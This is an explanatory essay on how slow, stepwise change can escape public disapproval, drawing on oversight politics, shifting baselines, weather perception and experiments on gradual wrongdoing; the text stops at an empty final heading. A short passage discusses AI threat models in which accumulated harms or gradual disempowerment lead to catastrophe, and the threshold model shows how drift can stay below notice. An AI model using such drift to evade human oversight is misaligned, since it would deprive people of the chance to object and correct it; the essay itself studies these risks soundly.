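# Gradual change that provokes no backlash, and how far disapproval can serve as a safeguard

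## How public disapproval restrains harm, and how slow change could avoid it

A backlash is open, collective opposition strong enough to penalize whoever made a change. Voters throw out a government, customers take their money elsewhere, staff resign or talk to reporters, a regulator opens an inquiry, and the press keeps the matter in view. These penalties come after the harmful step, but much of their value is in deterrence. A minister who expects to lose an election over a measure will often drop the measure. A society uses disapproval as a safeguard when it relies on people's objections to stop or reverse harmful changes.

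Drift, a large change made in steps that each look small, is the obvious way around that safeguard. If people compare each step only with the one before, they may not object to any of them, and whoever is making the change then has no backlash to fear. Ecologists, psychologists, sociologists and, more recently, AI researchers have worried about versions of this. The quality of their evidence varies, and many slow changes turn out to be harmless or welcome.

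### Waiting for the alarm

Part of the appeal of disapproval is that it is cheap. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. On patrol, members of Congress routinely check what agencies are doing, whether or not anyone has complained. With fire alarms, they wait until a constituent, a company or a newspaper complains, and then turn their attention there. Congress tends to prefer alarms, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), which takes the reason from the political scientist Morris Fiorina: patrols cost time and effort that win few votes, while alarms make headlines. This need not be laziness. The people whom an agency harms usually learn of it before any committee could, and they bear the expense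 of finding out. (Congress also does a good deal of checking that no alarm prompted.)

Famine is the classic case of public disapproval restraining harm. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that elections and a free press prevent famine, because a government that faces both cannot risk letting people starve in plain sight. ThePrint, an Indian news site, sets out the comparisons behind his argument. Famines recurred in India under British rule and ended abruptly once the independent country became a democracy; the Bengal famine of 1943 was the last large one. China was also self-governing but had no contested elections or free press, and a famine there killed tens of millions of people around 1960. But "prevent" may be too strong a word, since critics argue that the Bihar famine of the 1960s, in democratic India, meets Sen's own definition, and that free speech is not the only thing that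 keeps famines away.

India has ended large famines, but endemic hunger still blights hundreds of millions of lives there, according to an article in India Together. Sen (2013), in *Why is there so much hunger in the world?*, pointed out that India had more hungry people than any other country. The voters and newspapers that no government would dare to face after a famine have thus tolerated chronic hunger for decades. One possible explanation, from an essay on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, is that governments neglect old deprivations if politically active people press them only on new issues, such as a rise in consumer prices or a nuclear deal with the United States. Chronic hunger is not a case of gradual change, since it may hardly change from one year to the next, but it also has no particular day on which something went wrong.

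News coverage also favours sudden harm over slow harm. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which is unrelated to need. They concluded that coverage drives relief. They also estimated that a food shortage has to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on US television news as a volcano that kills one person, according to Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017). More recently, Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg studied more than 2,600 disasters since 2016. They found that foreign media favoured sudden catastrophes with dramatic images and largely passed over droughts and floods, according to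 the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026).

Speed only partly explains how much attention a disaster gets, because a flood can be very sudden; pictures and death tolls also matter. Newspapers in a country with a drought generally report it, but a slow disaster loses the attention of people far enough away to ignore it.

### Four conditions

For disapproval to restrain anyone, people must notice a change, judge it bad, know that others agree, and still be able to act. Suppose a bus company gets rid of half its drivers, and the morning journey into town goes from thirty minutes on Friday to sixty on Monday. The passengers notice because they are late for work, and they judge the change bad because they get nothing in return. They hear each other complaining at the stop, so each knows that others would complain too. The town council, which pays for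 the route, can still take the contract away. A company that expects this reaction will not make the cuts.

If the same thirty minutes are added gradually over thirty years, passengers may not notice each extra minute. If they do, they may blame traffic or accept the delay in exchange for some new stops. An annoyed passenger may keep quiet because the others at the stop seem content, when they are annoyed too and keeping quiet for the same reason. By the time everyone agrees that the route is hopeless, those who could afford a car have bought one, the council has closed its transport office, and the remaining passengers have nobody to complain to. Any one of these failures is enough to prevent an effective protest.

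People can mistake silence for contentment, and psychologists have produced something like this in a laboratory. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which smoke gradually filled a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. According to the course publisher Lumen Learning, people who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% of them had reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, it took more than 20 seconds on average for anyone to notice, and only 12% of the groups had reported it within four minutes. The usual explanation is that people looked at the others, saw calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong.

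The effect has limits. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, quotes a later study of video footage from several countries, in which bystanders usually intervened in real fights, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. Gradual harm, though, is probably more like thickening smoke, which is ambiguous for a while, than like a fight, which is easy to recognize. It is unclear how much the slowness itself mattered, because Latané and Darley did not compare slow smoke with smoke that arrived all at once.

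### A simple model of drift

A few lines of arithmetic make the worry about noticing exact. Let some quantity rise by *r* each year. People compare its present level with its level *L* years ago, so they have a moving baseline, a reference point that follows recent experience. They object when the gap between the two exceeds a threshold *T*. After *t* years the quantity has risen by *r* × *t* in total. *L* years before that, it had risen by *r* × (*t* − *L*). Subtract one from the other and the time drops out:

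gap = *r* × *t* − *r* × (*t* − *L*) = *r* × *L*

(This holds from year *L* onwards. Before then, people compare with the starting level, so the gap is *r* × *t*.) So if *r* is below *T*/*L*, people never object, however large the total grows.

Suppose a half-hour bus journey lengthens by one minute a year (*r* = 1). Passengers compare it with the journey five years ago (*L* = 5) and complain once the difference is more than ten minutes (*T* = 10). The difference reaches five minutes in year 5 and stays there, so nobody has complained after thirty years, when the journey takes an hour. A passenger who had kept the original timetable would have a fixed baseline, a reference point that doesn't change. For that passenger, the difference would reach ten minutes in year 10, and any further increase would prompt a complaint.

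Faster change gives a different result. At three minutes a year, the gap from the moving baseline grows toward fifteen minutes and passes ten during the fourth year. The passenger with the old timetable objects at the same moment, because a five-year memory still goes back to the start.

| Year | 1 minute a year: added since the start | 1 minute a year: added in the last five years | 3 minutes a year: added since the start | 3 minutes a year: added in the last five years |
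|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 90 | 15 |

The limit in this example is *T*/*L* = 2 minutes a year. A company that knew its passengers' memory and patience could stay just below that rate and add nearly an hour over thirty years without drawing complaints. At one minute a year, either a memory longer than ten years or a threshold below five minutes would be enough to stop the increase.

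This argument rests on assumptions that may not hold in real cases. The model assumes steady change, but real change is uneven, and a single bad year can make it noticeable. If the journey lengthens by one minute in each of four years and by seven in the fifth, the gap is eleven minutes and the passengers object. In the model, everyone also has the same short memory, whereas real people can learn from old timetables and grandparents what journeys used to be like. Researchers have measured how far back people's sense of normal reaches, for the weather among other things. Finally, everyone in the model has the same threshold. In practice, somebody loses patience at three minutes, and that complaint may show the others that they are not alone, so an objection can begin well below the average passenger's limit.

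People can also detect some harms without remembering how things used to be. A passenger whose shift starts at eight will notice the first morning the bus arrives at 8:05, however long the journey took five years earlier. A clear threshold like this serves as a fixed baseline. Where there is no such threshold, somebody has to maintain a baseline deliberately, for instance by keeping a running total of small departures from it and raising an alarm when the total passes a limit. Even then, the baseline only helps people notice the harm, and passengers who know the bus is slower may still stay quiet for any of the other reasons.

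Two common terms describe changes in standards rather than in quantities. The Overton window is the range of policies or opinions that people can support in public without serious political or social consequences. Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst, used the idea to explain why politicians seldom back a measure, whatever its merits, until public opinion has made it safe. Normalization is the process by which people come to treat something they once found strange or wrong as ordinary. It can happen without anyone arguing for the thing, if it is around for long enough.

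### The frog in the pot

Writers on gradual harm nearly always mention the frog that leaps out of hot water but sits in slowly heated water until it dies. The story has a basis in real experiments, but their history is messier than those who repeat or debunk it tend to admit. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs by nearly 4 °C a minute. A frog without a brain stayed where it was, while an intact one tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, used much slower heating to find out whether an animal could die of heat without ever trying to escape. He described this work in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* ("On the effect of very gradual changes in thermal stimuli on the sensory nerves").

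In the twelfth of these experiments, an intact frog sat on moss in a glass basin of water, free to jump away, behind a cardboard screen with holes to watch through. Over 95 minutes the temperature rose from about 23 to 39 °C, or roughly 0.17 °C a minute. The frog sat still throughout and was rigid from the heat by the end. Several repetitions had similar results. But a great many attempts with intact frogs failed, since a slammed door or a falling object could be enough to make the animal move. Every attempt at more than about 0.3 °C a minute also failed. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated two frogs more slowly, at about 0.12 °C a minute, and both stayed in the water until they stopped breathing.

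Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, put frogs in cold water and warmed it gradually. The frogs grew more and more active and tried to leave, a result that Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive, metaphors be damned* presents as the end of the myth. Researchers now also use a gentler test, described in *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use*, in which a frog sits in a warming metal box with a lid that it can push open. The frog's body temperature as it leaves counts as the highest it will voluntarily tolerate. *Heat-Induced Hatching* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Warkentin, 2025) reports that the speed of warming did not alter that temperature in young bullfrogs. The paper's own experiments used embryos of red-eyed treefrogs, which hatch early to escape eggs that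 are becoming too warm. The embryos hatched at about the same temperature whether the nearby water warmed by 0.21 or 0.39 °C a minute, with no clear difference between the two rates, though embryos in dry eggs hatched at lower temperatures than those in wet eggs. In the terms of the model, these animals seem to respond to heat from a fixed baseline, which does not shift with recent temperatures.

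The old and new results do not directly contradict each other. Hutchison's heating rate was about 1 °C a minute, roughly six times Heinzmann's. The bullfrogs heated most slowly did warm at Heinzmann's rate, but in a dry container. None of the later experiments heated frogs in water as slowly as Heinzmann or Fratscher did, so some frogs may stay put when heated very slowly in perfect quiet.

Either way, the frog story is not evidence about people. Public objection depends on records, newspapers and neighbours who compare notes, and frogs have none of these. Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, tested how people respond to gradual change, with the frog story in mind. Participants could contribute to a common good, and the experimenters subsidized their contributions, raising the subsidy either quickly or very slowly. An increase to an intermediate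 level had a modest effect at either speed. An increase to a high level had a strong effect when it was quick but only a modest one when it was gradual. A moving baseline with a threshold would produce roughly this pattern, because a small rise would make little impression at any speed and a large one would register only if it came fast. However, this is a single laboratory experiment, and it concerns a reward. People who respond sluggishly to a growing subsidy might still object to a growing harm.

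### Catastrophic risk from AI

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also uses the phrase "boiling frog scenario", for one of two routes by which AI could end in human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. On the decisive route, an extremely capable system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, many lesser harms, including manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and insecure systems, weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse. Disapproval offers little protection once an abrupt catastrophe has begun, since there may be nobody able to object afterwards. It looks more promising against an accumulating one, because there are many steps to object to and there is time to do it. But people who react only to dramatic events would wait for the final shock, and their backlash would come too late because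 a civilization cannot be restored the way a bus service can. A similar difficulty arises if AI replaces people step by step and they lose influence over their institutions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) hypothesizes. Kasirzadeh argues from scenarios and systems analysis, not from an observed collapse, so evidence on whether people object in time has to come largely from other kinds of slow change.

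## Fish stocks and the weather: how fast people's sense of normal moves

In a one-page essay published in 1995, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk again, and the smaller stocks became the new baseline. If a stock fell by 20% during each career, four successive generations would each report a 20% loss, but only 41% of the original fish would be left (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Pauly wanted his colleagues to treat old stories about catches as evidence, since these often described the sea as it was before any working scientist had seen it.

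Ecologists now use "shifting baseline syndrome" for any case in which people accept a degraded environment as normal because they have forgotten or never saw its earlier states. Pauly was writing about experts, so the problem is not limited to people who don't read the statistics. But he offered an argument rather than a survey, and there was still little evidence by 2020, according to Jones, Turvey and colleagues in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020).

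### Two kinds of forgetting

The syndrome covers two processes. In generational amnesia, people base their idea of normal on their own lifetimes, and older people do not pass on what they saw. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. Personal amnesia is the greater threat to disapproval as a safeguard because it could set in within a few years and affect everyone at once, while generational amnesia takes decades.

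The two claims also need different data. To show generational amnesia, researchers have to find that younger people have lower baselines than older people, and confirm the older people's baselines with environmental records, because older people may remember an abundance that never existed. To show personal amnesia, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly or check long-standing residents' memories against records. Comparing older and younger people provides little evidence about personal amnesia.

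Most of the evidence concerns differences between generations. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. The studies contained 77 measures of how people thought fish, wildlife, land, pollution or the climate had changed. The measures were too dissimilar to average properly, so Soga and Gaston used vote counting, tallying the direction of each difference regardless of its size or statistical significance. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. Younger people had the higher baseline in nine, although most of those differences were not significant. The remaining 13 were unclear or conflicting.

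Soga and Gaston's main figure of 86% (55 of 64 measures) leaves out the unclear measures. Including them lowers the share to 71%. Of the measures of depleted natural resources, mainly fish, 22 of 23 fitted the syndrome, compared with only 24 of 42 measures concerning climate change. Soga and Gaston suspect that publication bias explains part of the difference, since fisheries researchers often set out to find an effect of age and may not have published when they found none.

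Counting how many studies found an effect doesn't show how large it is. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference between ages. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries, so they are weaker evidence about the wider public. Every study surveyed people at a single point in time, so none can show whether a population's baseline falls over time or whether generations differ for some other reason. Few had detailed records to check people's memories against. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories matter much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. But some studies asked people how much had changed, and a seventy-year-old has had longer to see change than a twenty-year-old, so the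 older person would report more even if both answered accurately.

Where researchers have compared people's beliefs with records, people have been more accurate than the syndrome would suggest. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin in north-eastern China where the environment had declined and then partly recovered. Official counts of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Most respondents judged the trends in green space, water quality and fish correctly. People who had known the place longer knew more about it, as did those with more education, but age itself made no significant difference. People who got their information from television knew less about the area's earlier state. Some people who had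 been there during the decline said that things had simply improved, which suggests personal amnesia.

Younger people do not always have a lower baseline, either. Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues asked residents of two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees had become more or less common since their childhood (*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, 2026). The answers did not differ significantly between age groups, even beside the more degraded forest. This may be because older residents teach younger ones about the plants, or because the same species also grow in local orchards, where anyone can see them. Two communities are too few to support a general conclusion.

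### Two billion tweets

Weather is a better subject for studying forgetting within a lifetime, because instruments record it everywhere and people constantly talk about it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify tweets about the weather and checked the method by hand on 6,000 tweets. They measured how remarkable a temperature was, its "remarkability", by the volume of weather tweets in a county that week, after allowing for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users there.

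Moore and colleagues compared each county's temperatures with its average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990. They then tested whether the response to an unusual week depended on how unusual the previous 15 years had been. Comment on cold weeks faded as cold years accumulated, which would not happen if people's sense of normal never moved. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the 1981–1990 average prompted extra tweets at first, but not in a county that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise, and the effect of heat was smaller and more uncertain when the researchers included drier places. From the more precise results for cold weather, the researchers estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with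 years two to four counting most.

People might comment less on unusual weather because they have bought warmer coats or air conditioning and suffer less from it. To test this, the researchers used two programs that score positive and negative language to measure the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse in unusually cold weather and in unusually hot, humid weather. The effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature, so they had apparently got used to the weather without minding it any less.

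If everyone stops mentioning the heat, people are less likely to know that others mind it too, and that knowledge is one of the four conditions for disapproval to work. However, word scores are a crude guide to mood, and a failure to detect adaptation does not prove that none took place. Twitter users also differ from the wider population. A researcher quoted by Gizmodo described them as "young, highly educated, and urban", and said the study could show only how such people talk about weather on Twitter.

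### The measured memory in the threshold model

In the threshold model, people compare the present with the level *L* years ago, and under steady change the gap is *r* × *L*. Moore and colleagues' baseline is a weighted average of several past years, with weights *w*₂ to *w*₈ that add up to 1. If the temperature rises by *r* each year, the gap becomes:

gap = *r* × (2*w*₂ + 3*w*₃ + … + 8*w*₈)

The sum in brackets is the average age of the memories, so it replaces *L*. Equal weights would make it five years, and the extra weight on recent years brings it down a little. Suppose the climate warms by 0.03 °C a year. After a century it is 3 °C warmer, but the gap from a five-year-old baseline is still only 0.15 °C. Hardly anyone could distinguish that from ordinary year-to-year variation.

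The change is already large when measured against a fixed baseline. The global average temperature in 2024 was about 1.52 °C above that of 1850–1900, according to an estimate cited in *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves* (2026). Moore and colleagues used 40 runs of a climate model under a high-emissions scenario to project temperatures in the continental United States over the rest of the century. The projected temperatures rose far above 1981–2010 levels, but on average they were only slightly above the moving baseline of what people would have expected, and in 26% of years they were below it. If the yearly gaps from the moving baseline follow a bell curve, that percentage implies an average gap of about two-thirds of their standard deviation.

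The projection assumes that people late this century will adjust as Twitter users did around 2015, even at temperatures well outside the range of the data. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues thought people might find it harder to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods.

Historical records of droughts and floods suggest a longer memory. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared written records from northern China between 1470 and 1900 with rainfall and river flow reconstructed from tree rings. The researchers sorted the years in both series into five levels, from severely dry to severely wet. The two series agreed best when each tree-ring value was judged against a moving window of roughly 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. A simulation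 produced the same pattern when its chroniclers judged each year against the weather of their own lifetimes, but not when they judged it against a shared archive.

The years in a 20- to 40-year average are, on average, 10 to 20 years old. In the model, with the same threshold, people with that longer memory would notice a drift at a half to a quarter of the speed needed with a five-year memory. However, the pattern in the Chinese records is faint. The best window raised the correlation over the whole period by only about 5%, from 0.19 to 0.20, and the gain within 200-year stretches was at most about 20%. The two estimates of memory need not conflict, since recording a ruinous flood in a chronicle is quite different from tweeting about a chilly week in America.

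### Silence about weather, concern about climate

Someone who no longer remarks on a warm February may still worry about climate change. People learn about the climate from scientists, schools, newspapers and politicians as well as from the weather, and much of what they learn uses a fixed baseline. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that the link between remarkable weather and belief in climate change is not straightforward. In a first test, they found that belief across US counties was related to how temperatures compared with the moving baseline, even after allowing for warming since 1981–1990. Recent weather may therefore have some influence, but comparing counties cannot establish how much.

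Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, asked British adults how much the world had warmed since 1850 and how much more it would warm by 2050. Participants tended to overestimate both. This suggests that people's beliefs about global warming do not come only from a short memory of local weather, since someone who relied on a baseline from five years ago would have guessed that almost nothing had changed.

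People are also slower to see some weather as normal. Those who live in areas with record-breaking heat are more likely to think the weather is getting hotter, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Experiencing Record-Breaking Heat Days Affects Perception of Weather Trends*, an account of a study published in 2023. A record is a comparison with every earlier year on file, so it gives people a long-term baseline even if their own memories are short.

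But people can notice the heat without changing their politics. During the European heat waves of summer 2026, University at Buffalo's *How to Prove Anything with the Weather* described research in which personal experience of such heat did not change people's climate attitudes or policy preferences. The researchers also warned that any such study must first define extreme weather, which is harder than it looks. If their result holds, Moore and colleagues' tweets are weaker evidence of public apathy, because comment on the weather never drove opinion. Worsening heat would also be less likely to produce a backlash by itself.

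### The lake that stopped freezing

A different choice of data can make a slow change easier to see. As an undergraduate at Princeton, Grace Liu learned from newspaper archives and long-term residents that people used to skate on the local lake, which had not frozen over for several years. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by Liu's research group, describes how this discovery led to a series of experiments. Liu, Jake Snell and two colleagues published the results in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

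In the main experiments, 799 participants saw either a graph of winter temperatures or a chart of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data. For a fictional town with a tradition of skating, people who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With data from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group.

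A steady trend can look like a sudden break. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 0 °C, and the long-term winter average rises steadily from −2 °C to +2 °C over 80 years. Individual winters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Years since the start | Long-term winter average | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 °C | 98% |
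| 20 | −1 °C | 84% |
| 40 | 0 °C | 50% |
| 60 | +1 °C | 16% |
| 80 | +2 °C | 2% |

The chart would begin with a long run of frozen winters and end with a long run of open water. A viewer sees two blocks and looks for the border between them, although the climate changed gradually. In a follow-up with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data perceived a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an illusion, but it could still help the public object, since people who agree on when the lake stopped freezing can complain about the same event. People who monitor other slow changes, such as those in AI systems, could look for similar yes-or-no indicators.

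The experiments did not test memory, because both groups saw decades of data at once and so had a fixed baseline in front of them. Even the temperature group rated the impact fairly high. The researchers acknowledge that the lost skating may also have moved people in a way that a temperature graph did not. A higher rating also did not necessarily make people more willing to act.

According to NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy*, Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, thinks the result helps explain the appeal of the "climate stripes", a popular graphic that shows each year's temperature as a blue or red band, usually without labels. Dawson and colleagues tested the stripes in two experiments and found no sign that the unlabelled version made people see climate change as a greater risk. People who had seen it were less willing to take steps such as flying less. This does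 not refute the finding about the lake, because the stripes come in many shades, whereas the lake data gave only a yes or no for each winter. When the researchers added dates and temperatures to the stripes, people estimated past and future warming more accurately.

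## Experiments on wrongdoing that grows in small steps

A person who does wrong can often choose how fast to do it. A treasurer who wants to rob a club can empty the account in a day or take slightly more each month. If the members judge each theft against the last one, the second method should be safer for the treasurer. Experimenters can test this by showing two groups the same offence, built up gradually for one and committed all at once for the other, and counting how many people in each group object.

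### A jar of pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports a well-known experiment of this kind. In the first study, 76 people, most of them students, looked at 16 photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Under each photograph was an estimate of the amount. The experimenters supplied the estimates, but as far as participants knew, they might have come from another participant. Participants could reject each estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

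Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates. The group that saw the gradual increase approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% in the other group. The gradually rising estimates had already broken the 10% rule by the fourth round, when the jar held $10.01 and the estimate was $11.21.

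Gino and Bazerman designed the payments to resemble those of an auditor paid by the client. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. One time in ten, the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if they had approved a bad one. Approving a bad $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, against an average fine of 50 cents, so participants had little financial reason to either approve or reject it.

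In a second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own, with payment only for accurate ones. The gradual group approved 43% of the inflated figures, and the other group 12%. The gradual group's own estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the other group. The slow rise had apparently changed what they saw, but only by about a quarter of the gap between $10.23 and $14, so some of them had probably approved figures they did not believe.

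Oddly, only 26% of the gradual group in the first study approved the estimate in the eleventh round, which was just another 40-cent step, yet 61% approved the same estimate one round later. The eleventh photograph may have made the jar look emptier, since the other group's approvals were also lowest in that round. One of the second study's significance tests mistakenly treats the approval percentages as counts out of 100 in each group, although 74 people judging two rounds made only 148 judgements. Correcting this weakens the result but does not remove it.

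A bigger problem is that a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino account for the data in their joint papers. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino took part in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. Separately, a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article from The Atlantic. Gino denies wrongdoing.

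After the failed replication, the jar study is no longer good evidence that watchdogs treat slow and sudden cheating differently, though one failed replication does not prove that they treat them alike. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a related experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew. The experiment examined how people come to do wrong themselves and did not measure whether observers would have objected.

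### When the harm becomes rarer

A shifting standard can also make people more critical. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged in colour from blue to purple and asked them which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Likewise, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. The effect occurred even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

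According to Scientific American, independent raters had scored the faces and proposals in advance, so the researchers knew that the material had become milder and that people's categories had widened to include more of it. This could happen if people judge each case by its rank among recent ones. For example, if proposals are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a scale of harm, reviewers who reject the worst fifth will reject everything above 80. Once scientists stop submitting anything above 60, the worst fifth starts at 48, and a proposal that scores 50 now fails, although it would have passed easily before.

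Alarm can therefore outlast the harm that first caused it. A society that has nearly got rid of some abuse may complain as much as ever, but about milder things, and anyone who judged conditions by the volume of complaint would miss the improvement. This weakens disapproval as a safeguard in a different way from failing to notice drift. Continued alarm may also do some good, since people who keep raising their standards will keep pressing for improvement.

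The same mechanism should work in reverse. If the mildest proposals disappear and the rest are spread evenly from 40 to 100, the worst fifth starts at 88, and a proposal that scores 85 gets through. Scientific American reports that Levari and colleagues found this with colours, as people's concept of blue contracted when blue dots became more common. This gives some support to the worry that people stop objecting to a harm as it spreads. But people may be slower to narrow their concept of a threat than their concept of blue, because missing a real threat can be dangerous. The effect does extend beyond dots and faces. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes a later study by Sean Devine and others, in which seeing mostly thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women.

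In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam had described a similar widening over decades rather than minutes. He used the term "concept creep" for the way psychologists, and later the public, stretched words such as abuse, bullying and trauma to cover new kinds of behaviour and less severe cases. Levari and colleagues' results suggest that the words may have spread to milder cases because severe ones became less common. Haslam put more weight on a growing sensitivity to harm. Both explanations could be true, and neither settles whether the wider meaning is a mistake. Some behaviour that people now call bullying probably always did damage, and earlier generations were wrong to ignore it.

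### A governor in six steps

The people in these experiments had little more than a few cents at stake, whereas voters have more to lose from democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of a democracy by its own elected leaders. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their state who belonged to their own party and shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor, or remove them before the end of the term.

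In an earlier survey, 1,568 people had rated how harmful various actions were to democracy. From the mildest to the most harmful, the six that Yeung chose were:

1. barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organizations that help to run elections
2. supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. banning rallies in the state capital by extremists from the opposing party
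4. ruling by executive order because the opposing party's legislators had not passed laws the governor wanted
5. signing a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party a few extra seats although it had fallen in the polls
6. proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party would have more control over elections

One group saw these actions ordered from least to most severe, a second from most to least severe, and a third in a mixed order. A control group saw a governor do six unpopular but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill, delaying the budget and serving constituents poorly.

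Compared with the control group, people were 37% more likely to vote for recall at any given step when the governor's actions grew worse, 43% more likely when the order was mixed, and 81% more likely when the actions began with the worst offence and grew milder. The difference between the mixed order and rising severity was not significant. Yeung had expected a governor to do best by starting mildly and building up, but a mixed order worked about as well.

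These percentages are averages over all six steps, and the groups differed most at the beginning. After the first step, 30% of the rising-severity group had voted for recall, compared with 52% of the falling-severity group. After the second, the figures were 46% and about 68%. The mild start delayed objections to the governor but did not prevent them. By the sixth step the two groups had converged, and only 18 to 19% of each had never voted for recall, compared with 40% of the control group.

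Yeung suggests that some respondents may have added up the governor's offences and voted for recall once the total reached their personal limit. The average ratings make it possible to sketch how this would work. They ran from 50 for the mildest action to 68 for the worst, on a scale with 101 points. If the other four were evenly spaced between these, the totals would be as follows:

| After step | Rising severity: total harm | Rising severity: had voted for recall | Falling severity: total harm | Falling severity: had voted for recall |
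|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30% | 68 | 52% |
| 2 | 104 | 46% | 132 | 68% |
| 6 | 354 | 81–82% | 354 | 81–82% |

Both orders end at the same total, so a person with a limit below 354 would eventually vote for recall in either group, which would explain the convergence. A moving baseline would not explain it, because each action in the rising order after the first step was only about four points worse than the one before. People who compared each action with the previous one would have had almost no new reason to object, yet about half the group voted for recall for the first time after the first step.

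However, simple addition does not fit all the results. After two steps, the rising-severity governor had a total of 104, well above the 68 with which the other governor began, yet fewer people had voted for recall. Ratings like these may not be strictly additive. Yeung also suggests that people anchor on the first thing they learn about a leader, so a harsh opening makes them suspicious of everything that follows.

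The results may also overstate how much respondents cared about democracy. In the control group, 60% voted at least once to recall a governor who had done nothing undemocratic, so the undemocratic actions raised the final figure by only about 21 percentage points. Yeung also counted people as supporting recall from their first vote for it onward, even if they changed their minds at the next step. Voting to recall an imaginary governor has no real consequences, and respondents had never campaigned for this one.

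### Attack, then retreat

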